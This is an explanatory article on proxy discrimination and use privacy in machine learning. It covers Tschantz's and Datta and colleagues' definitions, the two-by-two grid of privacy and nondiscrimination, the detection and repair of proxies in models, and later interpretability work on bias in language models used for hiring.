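# Michael Carl Tschantz on proxy discrimination and use privacy in machine learning

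## Tschantz's part in the work, and how privacy relates to nondiscrimination

Proxy discrimination is, roughly, discrimination through a stand-in. A decision that should not depend on some fact about a person, such as race, sex or pregnancy, depends on it anyway because it uses other information associated with that fact. The usual example is a lender's use of zip codes, which indicate a lot about a person's race in a segregated country. Most recent discussion concerns machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones.

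If a bank removes the race column from its data before training a credit-scoring model, the scores may still depend on race. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, reports that researchers mostly think little of this safeguard, because a learning procedure can in effect recreate the missing column from the ones that remain. If race helped to predict repayment in the old records, then whatever helps to recover race will probably help too, and the procedure will tend to find it. The stand-in may be a single column, like zip code or taste in music, or a combination of columns that would each seem harmless alone.

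Systems can use private information through proxies, just as they can use protected traits. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) use the retailer Target as their leading example. Target deliberately predicted from shopping histories which customers were pregnant and marketed baby products to them, which drew criticism in 2012. They point out that the worry would remain if the company's software had gone straight from purchases to adverts without explicitly labelling anyone as pregnant.

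From here on, T is the protected attribute, which the decision should not depend on. P is the proxy, a feature or a value computed from features that can stand in for T, though authors disagree about what else makes something a proxy. Ŷ is the model's output.

### Who wrote what

Michael Carl Tschantz is a computer scientist at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. The dblp computer science bibliography's page *Michael Carl Tschantz* lists a 2012 Carnegie Mellon thesis on purpose restrictions (rules about what an organisation may use information for) and a 2015 paper with Amit Datta and Anupam Datta on automated experiments with the privacy settings of online advertising. Tschantz did not co-write the two 2017 papers on proxies, which are the one on use privacy and its companion, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017). Five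 Carnegie Mellon researchers wrote both: Anupam Datta, Matt Fredrikson, Gihyuk Ko, Piotr Mardziel and Shayak Sen. The companion paper argues that one can define the use of a proxy, detect it inside a model and repair the model. Its acknowledgements include Tschantz, among others, for discussions. A year later, Tschantz published a paper with Datta and Sen that compares privacy with nondiscrimination. Tschantz alone wrote the 2022 paper, which concludes that "proxy discrimination" names a cluster of concerns with no single definition.

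### Looking and intervening

The programs at issue are mostly classifiers, which sort people into categories. Tschantz explains them with the example of a parole board. An actuary gathers records of past parolees, each with features, such as age and education, and a label Y for whether a court convicted the person again within five years. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a model, which turns a new prisoner's features into a prediction Ŷ. The features don't include race, but they may well include the prisoner's zip code before prison.

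Suppose that the model clears 600 of 1,000 prisoners, and that 540 of the 600 have no new conviction. If 0 stands for "no new conviction", then Pr[Y = 0 ∣ Ŷ = 0] is 90 percent. This is an association, because the actuary counts outcomes only among the cases where the prediction happens to be 0. Now suppose that the board ignores the model and releases everyone, and that 700 of the 1,000 have no new conviction. Then Pr[Y = 0 ∣ do(Ŷ = 0)] is 70 percent, where "do" marks an intervention, meaning that someone has set the variable rather than observed it.

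The difference between looking and intervening also applies to a model's inputs. An analyst who looks at applicants from one zip code also learns something about their incomes, because zip code and income are correlated. If the analyst instead changes only the zip code on applications, that extra information disappears, and any change in the output comes from the model's use of zip code. Looking and intervening are guaranteed to give the same answer only when the analyst fixes every input at once.

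American discrimination law has a doctrine that roughly matches each of these. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, so it concerns causes. Disparate impact concerns outcomes. A neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer has no accepted justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case behind the doctrine, the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for jobs in which, according to Datta and colleagues (2017), the diploma had little to do with competence. Disparate impact is still in the Civil Rights Act, although Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, describes an administration hostile to it, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the federal employment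 commission is close to dropping its guidelines on it.

Privacy can also be divided into inferential privacy, which limits what an observer can learn about a person from a system's output, and use privacy, which limits what the information may be used for, whoever knows it. Datta and colleagues write that a system that respects use privacy must "simulate ignorance" of the protected fact. Neither kind of privacy guarantees the other. For example, a clerk who knows that a customer is pregnant but ignores it has not violated use privacy. An observer who doesn't know how a shop chooses its adverts may learn nothing from them, even if the shop chooses them based on pregnancy.

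### The grid

Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, arrange these ideas in a two-by-two table. The rows are the norms, privacy and nondiscrimination, and the columns are the ways of checking whether an output depends on T, by association or by cause.

Their notation has two kinds of probability. Fr stands for a frequency, so Fr[Ŷ = hired ∣ T = female] is the number of women hired divided by the number of women. Cr stands for a credence, a particular observer's degree of confidence. They also separate the attribute T from Tᵢₙ, the input field that records it. It is simple to change an entry in a form, but nobody can intervene on a person's race. It is hard even to say what that would mean, since a different race would probably have brought a different address, job and spouse. The system is a function s that computes Ŷ = s(Tᵢₙ, A), where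 A is the rest of its input. Below, t, t₁ and t₂ are values of the attribute and y is an output.

| | Associative | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| **Nondiscrimination** | Core of disparate impact: Fr[Ŷ = y ∣ T = t₁] = Fr[Ŷ = y ∣ T = t₂] | Core of disparate treatment: Fr[Ŷ = y ∣ do(Tᵢₙ = t₁)] = Fr[Ŷ = y ∣ do(Tᵢₙ = t₂)] |
| **Privacy** | Statistical nondisclosure: Cr[T = t ∣ Ŷ = y] = Cr[T = t] | Differential privacy: Fr[Ŷ = y ∣ do(Tᵢₙ = t₁)] ≤ e^ε × Fr[Ŷ = y ∣ do(Tᵢₙ = t₂)] |

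The condition in the top left cell holds when each outcome is equally common in every group, so that the firm hires the same share of women as of men. The condition in the top right holds when changing only the sex field on everyone's application does not change the hiring rate. Statistical nondisclosure, which goes back to the statistician Tore Dalenius in 1977, holds when seeing the output does not change an observer's confidence about T. Differential privacy is a standard for releasing statistics from a database. In that cell, T is one person's entire record, and no change to that record may raise the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε. When ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. When ε = 0, it is 1, and the formula becomes the one above it.

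So the right-hand column contains the same mathematics twice, and the left-hand column nearly does. Datta and colleagues fill the gap with a property they call indirect use privacy, which uses the same formula as disparate impact but with a private fact in place of race or sex. They could not find earlier work that proposed it, perhaps because it is so strict. If T is whether someone has cancer, it forbids releasing the fact that the person smokes, even if the neighbours already know it.

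Statistical nondisclosure, unlike the notions closest to it, must use credences, because what an output discloses depends on what the observer already knew. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor give the example of a published average height for Lithuanian women. Most readers learn nothing from it about the radio host Terry Gross, but a reader who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than that average can work out her height. Discrimination does not depend on an observer's beliefs. If a firm turns away every woman who applies, it does so whatever anyone knows or believes about it, and the quantity that matters is a count of people in an actual pool of applicants. This is why the 2018 paper allows both credences and frequencies for privacy but only frequencies for nondiscrimination.

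The two norms differ even though they share a formula. Race and sex are the standard protected attributes in discrimination law, and most people do not keep either secret. Privacy can also make discrimination worse. Datta and colleagues cite a study by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr on rules that stop employers from asking about criminal records. When they could not see an applicant's record, some employers seem to have used race as a proxy for it.

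### Where the columns agree, and where proxies come in

A lender that has deleted the race field passes the causal test automatically, since there is no field left to change. This makes deletion a weak safeguard. The lender can still fail the associative test, and the 2018 paper proves a theorem about when the two tests can disagree.

Suppose 100 white and 100 black applicants live in a town, and the lender approves only those on the north side, where 80 of the white applicants and 20 of the black applicants live. The approval rates are then 80 percent for white applicants and 20 percent for black applicants. Changing the race entry on every form would not change any decision. Approval therefore depends heavily on race under the associative test but not under the causal test.

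Now spread the two groups evenly, with 50 of each in the north. The approval rate is 50 percent for both groups, and it is 50 percent under either intervention. The theorem generalises this. If A, the other inputs taken together, is statistically independent of T, and every value of T occurs in the population, then a system passes the associative test if and only if it passes the causal one. The proof is short:

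Fr[Ŷ = y ∣ T = t] = Fr[s(t, A) = y ∣ T = t] = Fr[s(t, A) = y] = Fr[Ŷ = y ∣ do(Tᵢₙ = t)]

The middle step requires independence because it drops the condition T = t, which is legitimate only if knowing a person's T gives no information about the rest of that person's file. People usually call an input that is associated with T a potential proxy, so proxies matter exactly where the theorem's assumption fails.

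When the assumption fails, the two tests can disagree, but they may still agree. A lender might choose zip codes on a basis unrelated to race, and its approvals would then show no racial pattern. The disagreement can also go the other way. In the divided town, the lender could approve white applicants only from the north, but black applicants from the north plus three quarters of those from the south. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 80 percent, so the associative test would detect no disparity. But changing every applicant's race entry from white to black would raise the overall approval rate from 50 percent to 87.5 percent.

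Privacy researchers had independently reached the same idea. Differential privacy limits what an observer learns about a person if, as far as the observer knows, that person's record is independent of everyone else's. If two siblings are both in a medical database, an observer can learn about one from the other's record, and the limit can fail. Some researchers responded with stricter definitions, which allow the output to change only slightly even when a person's record and those closely associated with it change together. Datta and colleagues read these definitions as a ban on proxies, with the sibling's record as the proxy.

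They also find that researchers in the two fields had each developed the same remedy, in privacy to block unwanted inferences and in machine learning to equalise outcomes between groups. A preprocessing step transforms the data so that everything in it is independent of T. Any function of the transformed data, including the output of any later model, is then also independent of T. The guarantee holds only for the population, or the background knowledge, that the designer had in mind.

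### The 80 percent rule as a privacy bound

Exact equality is too much to ask of a real employer. American employment law has a rule of thumb under which a selection rate for one group below 80 percent of the rate for another may oblige the employer to explain itself. The 2018 paper restates this rule by borrowing the factor e^ε from differential privacy. For every pair of groups,

Fr[Ŷ = hired ∣ T = t₁] ≤ e^ε × Fr[Ŷ = hired ∣ T = t₂].

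The inequality has to hold with the groups in either order, so the lower rate divided by the higher must be at least e^−ε. Setting e^−ε = 0.8 gives ε = ln 1.25, or about 0.223. A firm that hires 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women exactly meets this threshold. A firm that hires 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women fails, because its ratio is 0.6, which would need an ε of about 0.51.

The published statement contains a small slip. The general definition behind it covers every output, so it bounds rejections as well as hires, whereas the legal rule compares only the favourable outcome. If a firm hires 95 percent of men and 80 percent of women, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.84, which passes the legal rule. But the rejection rates are 5 and 20 percent, a ratio of 0.25, which fails the general definition with ε = 0.223. The equivalence holds if it is restricted to hires, as in the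 formula above.

The two 2017 papers on proxies also use ε, but with an unrelated meaning. In those papers, ε is a threshold between 0 and 1 for how strongly a value inside a model must be associated with T before it counts as a proxy. In the 2018 paper, ε is how much inequality the test allows, and it has no upper limit.

Datta and colleagues say that their formulas capture only the core of the legal tests. Failing the 80 percent rule does not settle a disparate impact case, because an employer can plead business necessity, the defence that the job or the business requires the practice. Their formula for disparate treatment is further from the legal test. The Supreme Court has called proof of a discriminatory motive critical in such cases, but Datta and colleagues replace motive with cause, partly because it is unclear what motive would mean for software. An employer with an unconscious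 bias against women satisfies the causal formula for discrimination but arguably lacks the intent. Trials also tend to concern whether one plaintiff would otherwise have got the job, which is harder to establish than an effect across a population.

### Why no useful system is fair to every subgroup

The most surprising result to carry over from privacy to nondiscrimination is an impossibility proof. Dwork and Naor had proved that no system can release useful information and also guarantee statistical nondisclosure against every possible observer. The 2018 paper proves a narrower version, stated generally enough to cover both privacy and nondiscrimination.

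A firm has 100 male and 100 female applicants and hires 50 of each, so the hiring rate is 50 percent for both. But in the subgroup made up of all the men and the 50 rejected women, the firm hired 50 percent of the men and none of the women.

The same result holds for any numbers, as long as the firm hires some men and some women and rejects some of each. The subgroup "men, plus anyone not hired" then contains both sexes, but everyone hired from it is a man. If everyone hired or everyone rejected is of one sex, the disparity is already visible. The privacy version uses the same arithmetic. An observer might know about an applicant only that this person is either a man or someone the firm rejected. Of the 150 people who fit that description, 100 are men, so the observer puts the probability that the applicant is a man at two in three. After learning that the firm hired the applicant, the observer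 can be certain that the applicant is a man.

The authors concede that the subgroup is contrived, since it can only be identified using the hiring decisions themselves, and that the result may therefore seem uninteresting. They reply that Dwork and Naor's observer was also unrealistic, yet that proof still led researchers to stop seeking nondisclosure that holds in all cases. Anyone who demands equal outcomes will likewise have to say for which groups.

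Some subgroups are hard to dismiss as contrived. Suppose that ten of the female applicants are black and that all ten are rejected. "Black applicants" is then a natural group in which only men got jobs, and the firm may be discriminating against black women while treating women as a whole, and perhaps black applicants as a whole, no worse than anyone else. The result may also be chance. If the firm had picked its 50 women at random, it would have missed all ten about once in 1,700 tries, or about once in eight if only three of the women were black. As an auditor combines more attributes, as in the authors' example of Spanish women over 40, the groups get smaller and chance alone will more often leave one with no hires. The authors conjecture but do not prove that some simple description of such a group can always be found in a rich enough set of records.

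## The view that proxy use can be defined, detected and repaired

In their 2017 privacy paper, Datta and colleagues ask only for simulated ignorance, because no safeguard can reliably stop a retailer like Target from inferring who is pregnant. The retailer would meet this requirement if its system never drew that inference, or if the inference had no effect on the adverts it sent. In the companion paper on discrimination, the same requirement applies to a bank and its applicants' race. To enforce it, an auditor has to know whether a model uses the protected attribute, and Datta and colleagues argue that the auditor must look inside the model to find out.

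### Splitting a program in two

The authors treat a model as a program and cut it into two parts. An inner step q computes some value P from a person's features X, and the rest of the program, r, computes the output from the features and P:

P = q(X), Ŷ = r(X, P)

Most programs allow many such cuts, because the inner step can be any expression in the program's text, from a single test on income to the whole program. A model has proxy use of T if at least one inner step stands in for T and affects the output.

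In the strict version of the definition, P and T must each determine the other exactly, and some change in P must be able to change Ŷ. Real models rarely contain a perfect proxy, so the authors replace both conditions with measures. The association between P and T is

d(P, T) = 1 − (H(P|T) + H(T|P)) / H(P, T)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. H(P|T) is the uncertainty about P that remains for someone who knows T, and H(P, T) is the uncertainty about P and T together. The measure is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if P and T are independent.

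The influence of P is

Pr[r(X, q(X)) ≠ r(X, q(X′))]

where X and X′ are two people drawn at random. The auditor keeps one person's application as it is, swaps in the inner step's result for somebody else, and counts how often the decision changes.

A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some inner step has an association of at least ε and an influence above δ. The auditor chooses both thresholds.

### A loan model that looks clean from outside

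Suppose a town has four equally common zip codes, w₁, w₂, b₁ and b₂. Everyone in w₁ and w₂ is white, and everyone in b₁ and b₂ is black. In each group, half of the applicants have shown high interest in a loan and half have shown low interest. The bank lends to white applicants with high interest and to black applicants with low interest, who would probably turn the loan down.

Datta and colleagues show this rule in their diagram, but their text describes a slightly different one, in which the bank lends to all white applicants and to anyone with low interest. That rule would approve 100 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of black applicants, so the disparity would be visible.

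Under the rule in the diagram, the approval rate is 50 percent for both groups, so the association between race and outcome is 0. The form has no race field to change, so the simple causal test detects no effect either. But the program contains the step "is the zip code w₁ or w₂?", whose answer has an association of 1 with race. Replacing one applicant's answer with another's changes it half of the time, and each change reverses the decision, so the step's influence is 0.5.

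A bank might lend only in w₁ and b₁, which happen to be the suburbs. It uses zip codes, which reveal race, but whether an applicant lives in one of those two zip codes gives no information about race and has an association of 0 with it. The measure is meant to permit this bank, so it requires prediction in both directions. The full zip code determines race, but someone who knows only a person's race still has one bit of uncertainty about the zip code. Race and zip code together carry two bits, so d = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. With n equally common zip codes, half of them white and half black, d is 1/log₂(n), which is 0.1 for 1,024 zip codes.

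The paper's reason for this is practical. Given enough features, the inputs together will predict almost any protected attribute, so a ban on everything that predicts T in one direction would rule out most machine-learned models. The drawback is that a field can score low and still reveal a lot, as the zip code reveals everyone's race in the town with 1,024 zip codes. The protection for the suburban bank also depends on the threshold. A raw input counts as an inner step too, so in the four-zip-code town an auditor who set ε at 0.5 or lower would flag that bank as well.

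### Why the definition depends on how the program is written

The authors list four properties that a definition of proxy use should have:

- If T is itself an input and can change the output, the model has proxy use of T.
- If a model has proxy use and one of its inputs is computable from the others, then building that computation into the model does not remove the proxy use.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
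- If the inputs are independent of T, the model has no proxy use of T.

No definition that considers only a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy all four, though each sounds harmless. To see why, let T and A be independent coin flips, and let B be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so B = A ⊕ T. Suppose a model takes B and T as inputs and returns B ⊕ T. Since T affects the output, the model has proxy use of T, and it still does after someone adds A as an ignored input. B can be computed from A and T, so the model can compute B itself instead of taking it as an input, and it must still have proxy use of T. It now returns (A ⊕ T) ⊕ T, which equals A because the two Ts cancel. T no longer affects the output, so dropping it as an input should make no difference. But the model then uses only A, which is independent of T, so it cannot have proxy use of T.

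The paper avoids this problem by applying the properties to the program's text. A program written as (A ⊕ T) ⊕ T has proxy use because one of its steps uses T, and a program written as A does not. The two programs give the same answer for every person, but the definition treats them differently. The paper accepts this as a necessary consequence of the theorem.

### Detection, judgment and repair

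Because the definition refers to the program's text, the algorithm can detect proxy use by searching that text. It computes the association and influence of every expression in the program and reports each one that exceeds both thresholds. Datta and colleagues call such an expression a witness, and they prove that the algorithm finds every witness and reports nothing else. In the discrimination paper, they add that these guarantees hold "only in relation to an incomplete definition", since they do not claim to capture every kind of indirect discrimination.

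Not every witness is objectionable, so a person or team, called the normative judgment oracle, decides whether each one is acceptable. In one of the privacy paper's case studies, a model that predicted which Portuguese secondary-school students would struggle contained a test for low study time, which was a proxy for alcohol use. The authors would allow it, because study time is plainly relevant to grades. In another, a model for aiming contraceptive adverts at women, trained on a 1987 Indonesian survey, contained a test for low education, which was a proxy for religion. They considered that potentially concerning. The mathematics does not distinguish between these cases, so the method relies on the oracle to do so, and the authors assume that one is available.

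If the oracle rejects a witness, the repair algorithm replaces part of the program with a constant. It tries replacing the witness, its parts, and the branches it chooses between. For each, it finds the constant that reduces accuracy the least. It then keeps the most accurate version in which the witness falls to or below one of the thresholds. A fix always exists, because a constant has no association with anything. Each repair shrinks the program, so the process has to end. The authors prove that the final program contains no proxy use that the oracle rejects.

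This theorem does not guarantee equal outcomes, and the protection it gives depends on the thresholds. In the masked loan model with ε = 0.6 and δ = 0.3, replacing the zip-code test with a constant preserves 50 percent of the original decisions. Replacing one branch instead preserves 75 percent and lowers the test's influence to 0.25, which is below δ. If accuracy is measured by agreement with the original decisions, the algorithm selects the second repair. The bank might then lend to white applicants with high interest and to no black applicants. An auditor could catch this with a lower ε, because the whole program also counts as a step and its association with race would now be about 0.21.

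### The experiments

The main experiment uses the Adult dataset, about 48,000 records from the US census, with a label for whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the discrimination paper, Datta and colleagues treat a high predicted income as an approved loan. They removed gender from the data and trained a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no tests. The first test in the tree was on relationship status, a field whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repair left that test in place and replaced a test on education further down. This reduced the relationship test's influence and, in this case, the whole tree's association with gender.

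The privacy paper uses the same data with marital status as T, and again relationship status was a strong proxy. When the researchers deleted that field and retrained, the new tree contained a different proxy, which combined age of 31 or under, sex and a limit on capital losses, and exceeded 0.1 on both measures. This is probably the most useful result in the two papers for a practitioner, because it shows on real data that deleting a column can leave another proxy in the model.

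Two smaller datasets in the discrimination paper are less convincing. One comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a lawsuit over promotion exams taken by 118 firefighters in New Haven. The fire department promoted nobody because too few minority candidates had qualified, and the Supreme Court ruled for the candidates who sued. The paper represents the promotion rule as a decision tree with one branch for captains and one for lieutenants. The whole tree had an association of 0.044 with minority status, and the two branches had 0.051 and 0.060. The paper concludes that the branches reveal a racial pattern that the overall result partly hides. But these differences are tiny for 118 people, and the paper gives no margin of error. It also seems to swap the groups in one sentence, which reports that no non-minorities met the standard for lieutenant and three met the standard for captain. The rest of the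 explanation makes sense only if these figures refer to minorities.

The other dataset covers 125 Japanese credit applicants and includes an expert's rules, one of which rejects unemployed, unmarried women. After the authors removed gender and trained a decision tree, the association with gender was close to zero for both the whole model (0.005) and its first test, which checks for joblessness (0.020). The authors say a lender might justify the joblessness test as a business necessity anyway.

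To measure how much repair changes a model's decisions, Datta and colleagues built models with a known proxy. They trained one tree to predict students' grades and another to predict alcohol use, then inserted the alcohol tree at random places in the grades tree. The detector found it every time, as the theorem guarantees. The share of decisions changed by the repair rose linearly with the inserted proxy's influence, from few for a minor proxy to most for one that drove most decisions.

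Running time grew in proportion to the size of the dataset for decision trees and random forests (collections of trees that vote), and with the square of that size for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The number of steps to check is a bigger problem for logistic regression, because any subset of the terms in a sum can be an inner step. A model with 90 inputs has about 10²⁷ such steps.

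### What the authors concede

The method requires the full program and a representative dataset that records T. Firms often do not collect race or pregnancy status, so an auditor may have to infer them first. The authors think this is justified because the auditor has a different purpose from the model's operator. If the dataset lacks an association that exists in the world, the search will miss the proxy and never pass it to the oracle.

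The operator also has to be honest, because someone who wants to hide a proxy can rewrite the program. The masked bank could write its rule as "if the zip code is w₁, lend on high interest; otherwise, if it is w₂, lend on high interest; otherwise lend on low interest". The decisions stay the same, but two tests, each with an association of about 0.21, replace the one test with an association of 1. With ε = 0.6 and δ = 0.3, an auditor would flag the old program and pass the new one. Programs written honestly can have the same problem. The authors say that their implementation does not identify cases in which many different weak proxies together have a large influence.

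This matters most for neural networks, which spread their computations over a huge number of small steps. One could in principle write a network in the paper's language, but the program would be prohibitively large. The paper left both problems to later work.

### From linear models to language models

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solved a large part of the problem for one simple kind of model. A linear regression computes Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. They let an inner step include any fraction of each term:

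P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

Association is now the squared correlation between P and T, and influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of Ŷ. Allowing fractions gives infinitely many candidates, but it turns the search into a geometry problem. Each variable can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. The candidates with enough association lie in a cone around T, and the auditor looks for the longest one. An approximate search never misses a proxy, although it can raise false alarms, and it took less than a second on the paper's data.

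Yeom and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs. The input most closely associated with race had an association of 0.73, but a combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. An auditor who checked one input at a time would have underestimated the proxy. They also approximated the Chicago police's model for predicting who will be involved in a shooting, and found only weak proxies for race.

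In the crime model, one component with an association of 0.40 had an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied 14.5 times as much as the model's output. This is possible because other inputs cancel most of that variation. The result is harder to interpret because, as with (A ⊕ T) ⊕ T, it is unclear whether a model really uses something that it then cancels out.

For language models, researchers have mostly stopped trying to examine every step of the computation. They look at activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output, and search for directions in them that track race or gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) applies this approach to hiring. When prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by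 up to 12 percent between groups, and telling the models to avoid bias did not fix this. Neutralising the directions associated with race and gender while the models ran, a method similar to the 2017 repair by constants, reduced the gaps to typically under 1 percent and always below 2.5 percent, with little loss of performance. This is better evidence of practical value than anything in the 2017 experiments, but the method has no completeness theorem, so other traces of race or gender may remain in the model.

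*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) provides a counterpart to the masked loan model. The researchers found a direction that represents a job candidate's expertise and showed that pushing activations along it changes hiring rates. The internal signals that affect hiring differed by race and gender even where the decisions did not directly show a difference. An auditor who looked only at decisions could miss this, as Datta and colleagues warned.

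Finding the right part of a network is still difficult. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) describes a language model with an attention head, a component that in this case represents demographic identity accurately. Swapping in activations from a different group in one to three heads had no detectable effect on the model's predictions, although the test was too insensitive to rule out a small one. Swapping all 32 heads in the layer did have an effect, and for groups defined by age and political party it moved the predictions in the right direction in 59 percent of trials. The 2017 method could not handle many weak parts acting together, and they are a problem here too.

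Detection can also fail at the association step. Auditors commonly train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from the model's activations. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that the same probe on the same model scored 0.70 on a realistic set of texts but 0.55 on a sample of 100 sentences with fewer mentions of gender. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so an auditor with only the small sample could easily conclude that the model does not represent gender.

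## Tschantz's view that proxy discrimination has no single definition

Datta and colleagues chose one definition and built an auditing method on it. Five years later, Tschantz collected other researchers' definitions and found that they disagreed. The disagreement is easy to miss in everyday wording. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes a pattern in the population, which could exist even if no lender looked at a zip code, whereas "The credit-scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what a particular model does. Both sentences concern the same zip code (P), race (T) and credit score (Ŷ).

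### Seven elements

Tschantz breaks the definitions down into seven elements. Four are relations between two variables. In the other three, one of those relations brings about another.

| Element | Relation | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | P is associated with T | Zip code predicts race |
| Proxy use | P helps to determine Ŷ | Scores depend on zip code |
| Target unused | T does not help to determine Ŷ | The model does not use race |
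| Bottom line impact | Ŷ is associated with T | Scores differ by race |
| Consequential use | Proxy use brings about the bottom line impact | Scores differ by race because the model uses zip code |
| Capacity-induced use | Capacity brings about the proxy use | The model uses zip code because zip code predicts race |
| Substitution for the target | Not using T brings about the proxy use | The model uses zip code because it does not use race |

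Tschantz would not call something a proxy if it had no capacity, and would generally not speak of proxy discrimination unless the model used the proxy. The other elements are optional, but each makes the label more fitting.

The last three elements require more than two relations both holding. Suppose a model uses zip code, and its average scores for black and white applicants differ by 40 points. If the gap is still 40 points after an analyst enters the same zip code for everyone, it comes from something else, such as income, so the use of zip code is not consequential.

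Capacity-induced use and substitution usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose that race and zip code each help to predict default but, in an evenly mixed town, do not predict each other. Either would make the model accurate enough, but zip code data cost money, so a lender will buy them only if it is barred from using race. This is substitution without capacity-induced use, because the zip codes' usefulness has nothing to do with race. Capacity-induced use can occur without substitution when an algorithm, such as ridge regression, gives some weight to every useful feature. Such an algorithm might use zip code because of its link with race, and would still use it if it also had race.

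### Proxies by association

The simplest definition requires only that a feature have the capacity to stand in for race, so anything correlated with race is a proxy for it. Tschantz finds this definition in an interview with the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who said that zip code "of course is a proxy for race in our segregated society". An auditor can apply it without access to any model, and can flag features that lenders could use to discriminate even if none has done so yet. But almost everything is at least weakly correlated with race, as O'Neil went on to point out.

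Requiring a strong correlation does not solve the problem. The gene variant that causes sickle-cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the result of a test for the variant correlates with race. But a doctor who uses the test to predict the disease relies on what the gene does, and the patient's race adds little to the prediction. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test result a proxy for race, however strong the correlation.

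Datta and colleagues combine capacity with proxy use, and they measure capacity more strictly by requiring P and T to predict each other. Their definition therefore isolates the part of an input that carries the protected information. If only the last digit of a zip code indicates race, it picks out that digit rather than the whole code. It also gives the sickle-cell test a low score because most people of every race lack the variant, so race predicts the result poorly.

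Tschantz tests this definition on a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. Suppose each room has 64 lockers and members use them all equally. Like a full zip code in the loan example, a locker number reveals the protected attribute but scores low, at about 0.14, while the locker room scores 1. This seems backwards, since a proxy is meant to predict the target. Datta's group answered, in a personal communication that Tschantz reports, that the locker number can yield a proxy without being one, because a program can use it to work out the locker room. That seems a good answer for their auditing method, which checks the values a program computes and so will flag a test of whether the locker number is above 64.

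Pregnancy is a harder case for the two-way definition. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes *Dekker*, a 1990 European case in which the court regarded pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex and found that a decision based on pregnancy discriminated by sex. But sex is a poor predictor of pregnancy. If half of a firm's applicants are women and 4 percent of the women are pregnant, the association between pregnancy and sex is only about 0.02. The firm could reject every pregnant applicant, and an auditor checking for sex discrimination with any ordinary threshold would not detect it. The answer about lockers doesn't help, because pregnancy is a single yes-or-no fact from which a program cannot extract a better proxy. To detect this discrimination, the auditor would have to list pregnancy as a protected attribute too.

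Harmless uses can also meet the two-way definition. Suppose the gym uses members' locker rooms to predict which exit they will want to be picked up at. The locker room is still a perfect proxy for sex, but the prediction works because of where the room is.

### Capacity depends on the setting

Every definition that relies on association also has to specify a population. Tschantz imagines a hiring program sold worldwide but used only by American firms, mostly in Georgia and especially in Atlanta. One of its features is uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta, so it is not obvious whether the feature can stand in for race. Tschantz warns of "proxy fishing", because checking every subgroup would turn up some correlations by chance. The data used to train a model may also contain different correlations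 from the data used to audit it, so developers and auditors can disagree about whether a proxy is real.

Capacity also depends on the model's other features. It is hard to tell whether someone who speaks Polish at home is an immigrant without knowing whether the home is in Poland or Ireland. One could say that language is a proxy for immigration by itself, that it is a proxy only given the country, or that language and country are a proxy together. The data give no reason to prefer any one of these descriptions.

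Which proxies a model uses also depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose T equals the product of two features, X₁ and X₂. An algorithm that can only add up weighted features will reconstruct T poorly from them. If the data also contain X₃, a noisy copy of the product, the simple algorithm may use X₃, while a more powerful one may compute the exact product and ignore X₃. More powerful algorithms are generally better at finding proxies, but they are not always more likely to use a particular one.

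Finally, some proxies exist only in someone's mind. A manager might reject applicants with a certain hobby, falsely believing that most of them belong to some minority. The hobby has no capacity in the population. Tschantz writes that "bigots get to think proxies into existence" if an auditor instead measures capacity by the manager's beliefs.

### Proxies by cause

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) begin with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The descendants of T are the variables reached by following the arrows from T. They define a proxy as any descendant of T that "we choose to label as a proxy". In practice, they mean something observable that is significantly correlated with T and should not affect the prediction, such as a name or the language a person speaks at home.

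The best argument for this approach is that it gives an auditor something to change in place of race itself, such as the name on an application. It also makes the moral judgment explicit. Kilbertus and colleagues let T affect the prediction by any route that does not pass through a labelled proxy, so someone has to decide which variables to label.

A model is free of proxy discrimination, on their definition, if for every output y and every pair of values p and p′,

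Pr[Ŷ = y ∣ do(P = p)] = Pr[Ŷ = y ∣ do(P = p′)].

This compares the total effect of different values of P. In the 2017 measure of influence, the other inputs stay fixed when P changes, but here they may respond to the change. Tschantz shows the difference with a model that computes Ŷ = P + X₁ in a population where P causes X₁ to equal −P. If an auditor changes P from 0 to 1 and holds X₁ at 0, the output rises from 0 to 1, so P has influence. In the population, however, X₁ falls by as much as P rises, so the output is always 0 and the total effect of P is zero.

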